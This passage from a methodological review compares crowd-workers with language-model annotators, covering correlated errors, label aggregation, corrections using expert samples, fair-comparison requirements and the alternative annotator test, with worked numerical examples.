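The method assumes that, given the true class, annotators make errors independently. Suppose A is right 85% of the time, B and C are each right 75% of the time, and they disagree about a tweet as before. Under independence, B and C outweigh A, and the tweet is hate speech with a probability of 61%. But if C always gives the same label as B, C's label adds no evidence, and the probability is only 35%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models, two of which share much of their training data and prompts. In that case, assuming independence leads to the wrong label even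 when the calculation uses each model's true error rates.

A shared misreading also distorts the estimates of worker reliability. Workers who have all missed the exception for mockery agree about every joke, so the method rates them highly. A worker who has understood the exception disagrees with them and looks careless on the tweets that only this worker labels correctly.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend Dawid and Skene's method when annotators have different patterns of error. They also describe an extension called GLAD, which estimates how difficult each item is. The probability that annotator *m* labels item *i* correctly is

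$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. When β is zero, even the best annotator is guessing. GLAD can therefore account for items that many annotators get wrong, but it still treats their errors as independent once the class and difficulty are known.

Both methods also assume that every item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two datasets in which raters often disagree. The method assigned a single class with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. That confidence is misplaced where the disagreement is label variation rather than error.

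### How far different models share their errors

Having several language models vote can provide the benefits of a crowd only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 others. For pairs of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

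In the smaller group of models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group it was 42%, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose many of the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share errors. Kim and colleagues had no human test-takers for comparison. They found a similar pattern on a task closer to annotation, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from a human rating correlated at about 0.65 on average.

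Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested voting directly. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the reference label was the majority of 100 people. Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey research:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

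Here *k* is the number of voters, and φ̄ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For the nine models φ̄ was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. (The five workers who misread a fifth of the tweets have a φ̄ of 0.75 and are worth 1.25 votes.)

The nine models' majority label was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, the majority of nine independent voters with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the simple vote, at 70.7%. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors overlap more.

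Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable. ChaosNLI, the dataset that Kohli used, consists of items that people find contentious. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "entailment", nine models that choose "entailment" are scored as making the same mistake, though both labels are defensible. But this doesn't explain most of the overlap, since the models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

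Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three such datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws labels at random from the pool for each item. The reference labels come from the same people, so a misreading that most of them share counts as correct rather than as a shared error. The comparison therefore probably favors people.

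Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same datasets and found them worth about two votes by the same formula, and 1.7 on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Replacing at most two of the five or seven most accurate models with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

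Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their remaining errors may overlap even more.

Models also make poor checks on one another for this reason. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the reference overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes that both made counted as correct. Combining people with models seems to work better. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024) found that combining a good model's labels with a crowd's produced better labels than the model's alone, presumably because the crowd and the model erred on partly different items.

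### Splitting a model's errors between the task and the model

If a model and people make the same errors, the task itself may be at fault. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way of estimating how much of a model's error the task causes. Two people label a small sample with the same codebook as the model, and the researcher compares both with the reference labels. If *h* is the people's error rate and *m* is the model's, the part due to the task is

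$$T = \frac{h}{h + m}\, m$$

and the rest, *m* − *T*, is due to the model. Xu and colleagues designed this for ordered scales, such as ratings from 1 to 4. They apply the formula once to errors of one step, which often come from unclear boundaries between categories, and once to larger errors, which do more damage to later analysis.

Suppose people and the model each mislabel 20 of 100 texts. The formula gives *T* = 0.2/0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1, which attributes half of the model's errors to the task. If both mislabel the same 20 texts, the task is probably responsible for more than half. If they mislabel completely different texts, there is no sign that the task is responsible for any. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the two error rates, not which texts each got wrong.

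Xu and colleagues tested their method on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's response builds on what a student said. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the part due to the model shrank, while the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point on every task. The formula by itself produces much of this stability, which they take as support for the method. If people mislabel 5% of texts and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, *T* falls only from 4.4% to 4.0%, whatever the reasons for the model's errors.

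Xu and colleagues also suggest that *T* shows how much error will remain after the best possible prompting. However, *T* approaches zero as a model's error rate does, so it can't be a fixed floor. Careless human labelling would also raise *T*. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing two experienced graduate students and giving them breaks and unlimited time. But their main results use only 20 texts per task, so a single mistake by one student changes the human error rate by 2.5 percentage points.

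Counting the texts that both people and the model mislabelled would be a better test. Xu and colleagues could do this with their existing data, because the students labelled a sample of the texts that the models labelled. If people and the model each mislabelled 20% of texts independently, both would be wrong on about 4 texts in 100. A much larger overlap would suggest a common cause, such as a gap in the codebook, an ambiguous text or a label whose usual meaning misleads both people and models.

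### A false gap between two groups

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and shared errors can then create differences that don't exist. Suppose that 20% of the tweets in each of two online communities are hate speech. A model's sensitivity is the share of hate speech that it labels as hate speech, here 0.8. Its specificity is the share of other tweets that it correctly leaves unlabelled, here 0.9. The measured rate in both communities is

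$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.24$$

This is too high, but a comparison of the two communities would correctly show no difference.

Now suppose that people in the second community often mock prejudice and the model mislabels many of their jokes as hate speech, so its specificity there is only 0.8. The measured rate becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the second community seems to have a third more hate speech than the first.

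Labeling more tweets won't remove this gap and will make the false result more convincing. With 100 tweets from each community, the eight-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so a researcher would probably attribute it to chance. With 1,000 tweets from each it is 4 standard errors, and with 10,000 it is more than 12.

Majority voting helps only to the extent that errors are independent. A majority vote of five workers with these error rates and independent errors would measure 19.5% and 23.5%, which halves the gap. Five workers who all misread the jokes would reproduce the full gap, as would five runs of the same model.

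When a model has the same error rates in both groups, the measured difference between the groups can shrink. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would give measured rates of 24% and 31%. The difference would fall from ten points to seven, and a small study might miss it.

The direction of errors can also vary between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes lenient models, which make a platform look safer than it is, and models that favour neutral labels, which make public opinion look more moderate. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project could therefore reverse a finding without changing the analysis.

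Camuffo and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias a finding if its errors are related to the variables under study. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Thirty-seven labelling tasks repeated with models

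*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. It ran each test with the reference labels and again with a model's labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

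| Labels from | No difference in the reference labels, but a significant one in these | A difference in the reference labels, but none in these | A significant difference in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall rate of wrong conclusions, which is the average of the first column and the sum of the other two, was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama-3.2-1B. Random labels rarely produced false differences, but GPT-4o's labels did so in a quarter of the cases where no difference existed. For several models and tasks, the models' errors also did more harm than the same number of random errors would have, as expected if many of the errors were systematic.

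More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, some models' labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. How well human annotators agreed on a task didn't predict how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions on it.

Researchers can also choose a model and prompt to get the result they want, which is the risk the study's title refers to. In 94.4% of cases where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

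The 31% figure isn't an estimate of how many published findings based on models are wrong. The study judged conclusions by whether the test on the reference labels was significant at the 5% level, so a change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counted as an error. Disagreements were most common near that threshold. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and may not resemble the questions researchers ask. The models date from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones would probably do better. The study also removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, so real datasets could be harder.

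The study's main limitation for a comparison with people is that it didn't repeat the tests with labels from ordinary crowd-workers. So it doesn't show how often a crowd that shares a misreading would have reached the wrong conclusion on the same hypotheses.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Statistical methods can remove a model's systematic errors from a finding without correcting each label. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, experts label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses it to adjust the results for the whole collection. The method replaces each label with

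$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

where *ĝ*ᵢ is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other information about the text. *R*ᵢ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, *Y*ᵢ is the expert's label, and πᵢ is the probability that the text would enter the sample. For most texts the formula uses the prediction alone. For texts in the sample it adds the error of the prediction, scaled up because each of these texts stands in for many that no expert saw.

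Suppose experts label a random 500 of the 10,000 tweets from the second community, where the model labelled 32% of tweets "hate speech". They find that half of the tweets the model gave that label deserve it, and so do 5.9% of the others. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059, which is the true 20%. Doing the same for the first community removes the false gap between the two.

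Adding the model's labels to the 500 expert labels still reduces the standard error of the estimated rate from 1.8 points to 1.5, which is equivalent to adding about 170 more expert labels. The gain is fairly modest because this model is right only 80% of the time in this community.

Researchers disagree about how much these corrections help. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with a similar method, prediction-powered inference. On average, both gave more accurate estimates than a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets. *LUCID* (2026) applied design-based supervised learning to labels for the steps in language models' reasoning. With 200 expert labels, the method's error was less than a seventh of the error from using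 the expert labels alone. At around 1,200 labels the two were equal, and between about 2,900 and 17,000 the expert labels alone did slightly better.

*Large Language Model Hacking* was less favourable to corrections. They reduced false differences to about the expected rate, but raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing expert and model labels. Using 1,000 expert labels and no model gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth and still leave it too uncertain to count as significant. Uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because they make researchers too confident about all differences.

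Design-based supervised learning requires researchers to know the probability that each text enters the expert-labeled sample, and that probability must be above zero for every text. A sample of whichever texts were easiest to label doesn't meet these requirements, and neither does a sample of last year's tweets when the model labels this year's.

The expert labels must also be correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated two fallible coders labelling a sample, with errors that tended to fall on the same difficult items. The researchers then used the coders' combined labels to correct a machine's labels and estimated how strongly one variable was related to the true label. In all three scenarios, the estimate was at least 41% too low, and its 95% confidence interval never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions of each.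 The correction had replaced the machine's errors with the coders' errors, and combining the two coders' labels didn't help because their errors overlapped.

The estimate of how common the label was proved much more accurate, with an average error of less than one percentage point. The coders' errors nearly cancelled out in the total but still weakened the measured relationship between the label and the other variable.

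Chew and Williams propose that an expert review a random part of the coders' sample. Their method uses the reviewed labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected sample to correct the machine's. In a simulation, its confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. A test on Wikipedia comments with real crowd-workers' labels gave similar results. But that test estimated the true labels from other crowd-workers' answers, using Dawid and Skene's method, so a misreading shared by the whole crowd would have counted as correct.

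Reviewers can use their time efficiently by looking mostly at items the coders disagree on. Chew and Williams warn that some of the items the coders agree on must also have a chance of being reviewed. An expert who sees only the disagreements will never correct a joke that every coder has mislabelled as hate speech.

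## What a fair comparison requires

Researchers usually compare crowd-workers with a language model by giving both the same items and scoring their answers against reference labels. A gap between the scores may come from the annotators, but it may also come from the researchers' choices about instructions, reference labels or working conditions. Six requirements guard against this, and failing to meet any of them can produce a false result.

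### Equal information

Suppose a model receives each reply together with the tweet it answers, while workers see only the reply. The model will probably label sarcastic replies more accurately, and the researcher may conclude that it is better at recognising sarcasm, when its advantage came from the extra context.

A fair comparison gives crowd-workers and the model the same guidelines. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators agreed with each other far more often when they had detailed guidelines than when they had only a short definition. If a researcher gives the model a ten-page codebook and the workers two sentences, the comparison is largely between two sets of guidelines.

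A model may also have learned a dataset's labels during training, which will make it look better than it would on new material. Calderon and colleagues warn that two datasets in their experiments, SummEval and MT-Bench, are public and may have been in some models' training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by using items that experts labelled recently and haven't published.

### Whether both sides should read the same text

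Researchers disagree about what counts as equal instructions. Some think workers and models should read identical text, because otherwise a researcher can raise one side's score by improving its instructions. Others think each annotator should get the wording that suits it.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for the second view. Human annotators read the guidelines, label practice texts and learn from corrections, which often never get into the written guidelines. A model that receives only the guidelines misses these corrections, so someone has to write them out.

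Kim and colleagues ran their test on medical abstracts in which annotators had marked disease names and sorted them into four categories. GPT-4o labelled five sample texts, and a program compared its labels with the correct ones. GPT-4o then analysed the mistakes and rewrote the guidelines. In another version, a human expert revised the guidelines using GPT-4o's report on the mistakes. A label counted as correct only if both the marked words and the category matched.

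| Instructions for GPT-4o | F1 |
|---|---|
| A short description of the task | 0.36 |
| The human guidelines, pasted into the prompt | 0.46 |
| The guidelines after GPT-4o rewrote them | 0.50 |
| The guidelines after an expert revised them | 0.58 |

Some of the mistakes show what the original instructions left out. The human annotators marked "tumor" as a disease because a medical vocabulary the project relied on lists it as one. GPT-4o often didn't mark it, which is defensible, since a tumour is a mass of tissue and can be seen as a symptom. In this case, the annotators had information that GPT-4o lacked, even though both received the same instructions.

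However, the study doesn't show that the revised guidelines make a comparison fair. It didn't test people with them, and people might have improved too. The revision also used the correct labels for the sample texts, so the model received corrections that a crowd-worker on an ordinary task would not.

Requiring identical text for workers and models has its own weakness, because the choice of text can change which of them scores higher. Suppose workers score 75% with guidelines written for people and 78% with guidelines written for models, while a model scores 70% and 80%. The workers lead by five points with the first guidelines, and the model leads by two with the second.

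If resources allow, a researcher should therefore test both the workers and the model with both versions of the instructions and report all four scores. Otherwise, it seems fairer to match the content of the instructions and the effort spent on them than to match their wording. The workers and the model would get the same rules and the same decisions on difficult cases, and the researcher would run as many pilot rounds on the workers' instructions as on the prompt. Training workers with feedback and revising the model's prompt would then count as the same kind of preparation.

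### A reference label that neither side produced

Researchers often use the workers' majority vote as the reference, which favours the workers because each worker's vote counts towards it. Suppose three workers label each tweet as hate speech or not. Two of them are right 75% of the time and err independently, while the third clicks at random. The third worker would match the majority on about 69% of tweets, because the random click decides the vote whenever the other two disagree. A model that labels at random would match the majority only 50% of the time.

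Using a model's labels as the reference favours models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label the same 200 excerpts from community conversations. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the majority vote of five people. The choice of reference can therefore change a model's score considerably, though this result alone doesn't show which reference was better.

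### Workers who use models

A reference dataset that appears to be human-labelled may contain a model's labels, because workers can use language models themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the figure at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making models harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that 34% of participants said they had used a model to help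 answer open-ended survey questions.

These figures are for writing, where a model saves the most effort. A worker who only has to click "hate speech" or "not hate speech" has less reason to use one, but also leaves no text for a researcher to examine. Reliable rates for labelling tasks are hard to find, and the older estimates may be too low because models have become much better and more widely used since 2023.

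Even a modest amount of copying can distort a comparison. Suppose five workers are each right 75% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and they all err independently. The model appears to be right 74% of the time when scored against the workers' majority vote. If each worker instead copies the model's answer on a random 30% of tweets, the model appears to be right 86% of the time. Its real accuracy is still 80%, and the majority vote's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%.

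### People who see a model's suggestion

Some researchers show annotators a model's label and ask them to check it. Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of this in a pre-registered experiment (one whose hypotheses they recorded beforehand) with 410 crowd-workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, the first as plain text, the second as text that disclosed the AI source, and the third as answers already highlighted.

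Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's 40% of the time. With suggestions, they overlapped 81% to 87% of the time. When a label counted only if all five workers agreed, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% with highlighted answers. A researcher who measured only agreement between workers could mistake the increase for better work.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Some labels' results changed a lot. For example, unaided workers found four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

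The workers agreed only weakly on this task, and some of the suggestions may have correctly identified things they had missed. The experiment had no independent expert labels, so it can't distinguish good advice from undue influence. It still shows that a comparison is unfair if one side has seen the other's answers.

Checking suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

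### Whole processes, with quality checks on both sides

A fair comparison tests the best practical procedure with workers against the best practical procedure with a model, because researchers don't usually rely on the label of the first person who accepts a task or a model's answer to the first prompt they write. For workers, the procedure may include a qualification test, training, hidden control questions and a vote among several workers. For a model, it may include a pilot to revise the prompt, structured output and a rule for handling refusals.

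A fair comparison applies quality checks to both the crowd-workers and the model, because checking only one of them can change which does better. In a study by Liu, Soderland and colleagues, better training and screening raised the precision of crowd labels from 0.50 to 0.77. A model with a precision of 0.65 would have beaten the crowd before those changes but not after.

Crowd-workers and language models also differ in cost. A vote of five workers may be more accurate than a single model call but cost a hundred times as much, and a researcher could spend the difference on experts who correct a sample of the model's labels. Accuracy at the same total cost may therefore be more useful than accuracy per label to someone choosing between workers and a model.

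### Workers, models and prompts fixed in advance

Researchers should choose their prompts before they see the results. For example, in *AltRA-Test* (November 2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets to see whether each could replace a human annotator. With one standard way of prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When each model was given whichever of up to five prompting techniques worked best, they passed in 95 (47%).

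Part of this increase may be real, since different models may need different prompts. But trying several prompts and keeping the best also makes a model more likely to pass by luck. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing with any one prompt, it has a 23% chance of passing with at least one of five, assuming the results are independent. (Results for different prompts overlap, so the true figure would be lower.) Researchers can still find a prompt that suits each model without inflating its score if they choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another.

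The same problem arises with human workers. If accuracy varies between workers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average accuracy of three randomly chosen workers will typically differ from the average of all workers by about six points, even if each of the three labels a million tweets. A study with three unusually careless workers may wrongly suggest that models outperform people. Only recruiting more workers can fix this error. Likewise, testing one model provides evidence about that model, not about language models in general.

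### Matched working conditions

Session length, batch size and the time between tests all affect results. If workers label 50 tweets per session and a model gets 1,000 in one prompt, the model may make more errors only because the prompt was too long. If workers are tested at the end of a four-hour shift and the model gets one tweet per call, the workers' errors may come from fatigue rather than from misunderstanding the task.

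Retests need the same care: both sides should wait equally long, unlike the reader and the models in Shvets's study.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone described the general problem in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention, time and the form of the test. Firestone was mainly concerned with claims that people and machines perceive the world differently. An image-recognition program may label a picture that looks like noise as a bird, while a person says it looks like nothing, but only the program had to choose from a fixed list. In experiments by Firestone and a colleague, people who had to guess the program's label did much better than chance.

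Firestone suggested three ways to make such comparisons fairer: imposing human limits on the machine, imposing the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In annotation, a researcher could take the first approach by showing a model tweets one after another in a long conversation, or the second by showing each worker a single tweet. Kim and colleagues took the third approach with their guidelines, though they didn't test people.

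Whether a comparison is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out whether people can apply a codebook as well as a model, the researcher should remove problems such as tiredness, haste and an answer format the model can't follow. To decide whether to use workers or a model for a real project, the researcher should leave these problems in, because the dataset will contain tired workers' errors or the model's unreadable answers.

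### Errors reported by kind

Total accuracy doesn't measure how much harm an annotator's errors do. In the earlier example, a model that scattered its errors and one that counted every strike as a protest had the same accuracy but did very different amounts of harm.

An overall score can also hide trade-offs. When the expert in Kim and colleagues' study of disease names revised the guidelines, the overall F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.58. F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.51 for disease names that describe another noun, as "cancer" does in "cancer patients", but fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for phrases that mention several diseases at once. Anyone who needed those phrases would have been better off with the older guidelines.

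Errors can also differ between groups of people. Omar and colleagues tested models on judging whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. Four models passed their test for replacing an annotator when compared with all annotators together. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Those failures don't prove that the models were worse than a typical member of that group, since a model can also fail because the evidence is too weak.

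A useful report would list how many errors crowd-workers and language models each make in every category and in which direction, how many items each leaves without a valid label, and how many errors they share. It would also show how often an annotator of either kind repeats an error when asked again. These figures help separate slips from misreadings, though researchers still have to read some of the items to be sure.

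### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, which meets some of these conditions. It gives a yes-or-no answer on whether using a model is a justified alternative to recruiting another human annotator. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets aside one person, *j*, and compares that person and the model with everybody else. For each item *i*, the model's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model:

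$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

Here *m* is the number of people who labelled the item, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's label and *h*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) is person *k*'s label. Person *j* gets a score in the same way. Neither the model's label nor person *j*'s counts towards the reference, so workers don't vote for themselves.

The model gets a point on each item where its score is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point where theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point. The model's share of possible points is ρᶠ and the person's is ρʰ. The researcher then tests whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test statistic is

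$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j / \sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation, across items, of the person's points minus the model's. A strongly negative *t* means that the model "wins" against this person.

The researcher repeats this for every person. Running several tests raises the chance that the model wins by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which requires smaller p-values. The winning rate, ω, is the share of people against whom the model wins, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

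They recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money and effort.

### A worked example

Suppose workers A, B and C and a model each label 100 tweets as hate speech or not. The model disagrees with all three workers on 8 tweets. A is the only one to disagree with the other three on 14 tweets, B on 9 and C on 2. On the other 67, either all four agree or they split two against two, so every comparison is a tie.

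| Worker set aside | Model's share of points | Worker's share of points | p-value with ε = 0.1 | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.86 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.005 | Yes |
| C | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.10 | No |

The model loses a point only on the 8 tweets where no annotator agrees with it, so its share is 0.92 each time. With three tests, the corrected limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the second and 0.027 for the third. The rule finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The model beats A and B, so ω is 0.67 and the model passes.

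The result depends heavily on ε. With 0.05 instead of 0.1, the model beats none of the three annotators. If the annotators had been experts, the recommended ε would have been 0.2, and the model would have beaten all three with the same labels. In Calderon and colleagues' own data, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. They accept any value that the researcher can justify, but a researcher who picks ε after seeing the results can often decide whether the model passes.

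The test can also mislead when one label is very common, so Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gives the top score would pass because it would tie on most items.

### A version for crowds

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowd-workers often don't do. Omar and colleagues' version removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a small margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

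By default, that margin is a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.70, the alpha of the mixed group may fall by up to 0.03.

When people hardly agree, this margin is so wide that random labels can pass the test. In simulations, a model that labelled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

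One real dataset of images had independent correct labels, so the test could also be checked against them. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of these passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### What a pass allows

Passing the test justifies using this model, with this prompt, in place of one more annotator like those in the sample, on items like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the model is better than the workers. To test that, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to zero and using correct answers as the reference. In the worked example, the model would then not win against any of the workers.

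Passing a test against individual workers also doesn't justify replacing a whole crowd with one model. On a couple of hundred tweets, a model that is right 80% of the time would usually pass against workers who are each right 75% of the time. But if the workers err independently, replacing the majority vote of five of them with this model would roughly double the number of errors.

Poor annotators make the test easier for a model to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose poor annotators on purpose, and ask researchers to report how well the human annotators agreed. Reporting agreement exposes careless workers, but not workers who agree because they all made the same mistake.

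In the worked example, suppose the 8 tweets where the model disagreed with all three workers are jokes that mock prejudice. The workers missed the exception for mockery and chose "hate speech", while the model correctly chose "not hate speech". The test counts these correct labels as the model's only losses. A second model that repeats the workers' mistake on all 8 tweets, and otherwise gives the same labels as the first, has no losses and beats all three workers. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority label, whether or not the majority is right.

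Omar and colleagues say that no test that uses human annotations as the reference can detect errors that the model shares with the people. They also simulated people who tended to choose the same wrong label when they erred, and models that did not. In this simulation, the original test passed 18% of the models that were less accurate than the people, and the new test passed 2%. However, the simulated people erred on different items, so the majority was usually right, and the simulation doesn't cover cases where everyone has misread a rule.

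One variant of the original test is better suited to comparing crowd-workers with models. An expert labels the sample, and the researcher scores the model and each worker by how often their labels match the expert's rather than the other workers'. In the example, the model would get credit for the 8 jokes and the workers would not. The variant depends on the expert being right and, like Chew and Williams's correction, on the sample including tweets that everyone agrees on.

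## What direct comparisons of crowd-workers and models have found

Researchers began comparing crowd-workers with language models within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In most of these comparisons, models did much better than single workers and slightly better than a well-run crowd.

### ChatGPT against single workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant, what stance it took and which of 14 policy frames it used. On average the model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers', at about a thirtieth of the price.

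The model and the workers got exactly the same instructions, taken from a codebook the researchers had written for trained student coders. The students supplied the reference labels, so neither the model nor the workers were scored against their own labels. The model received each text in a new chat. The researchers also added 339 English tweets from January 2023, in case the model had memorised older ones. Its accuracy on relevance was only 59% on the new tweets, against 70% on the earlier ones. The researchers attribute the drop to tweets about particular suspended users, for which the instructions had no example.

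Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. Two trained students agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd-workers 56%. These figures are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT's measure one model's consistency with itself and the others measure agreement between different people. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, workers matched their own earlier labels more often than they matched each other's, so some of the gap would exist even if ChatGPT were only as consistent as an ordinary worker.

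Accuracy was measured only on texts where two trained coders agreed, which excluded many of the hardest ones. This probably didn't favour the model, because its lead tended to be larger on tasks where the trained coders agreed less.

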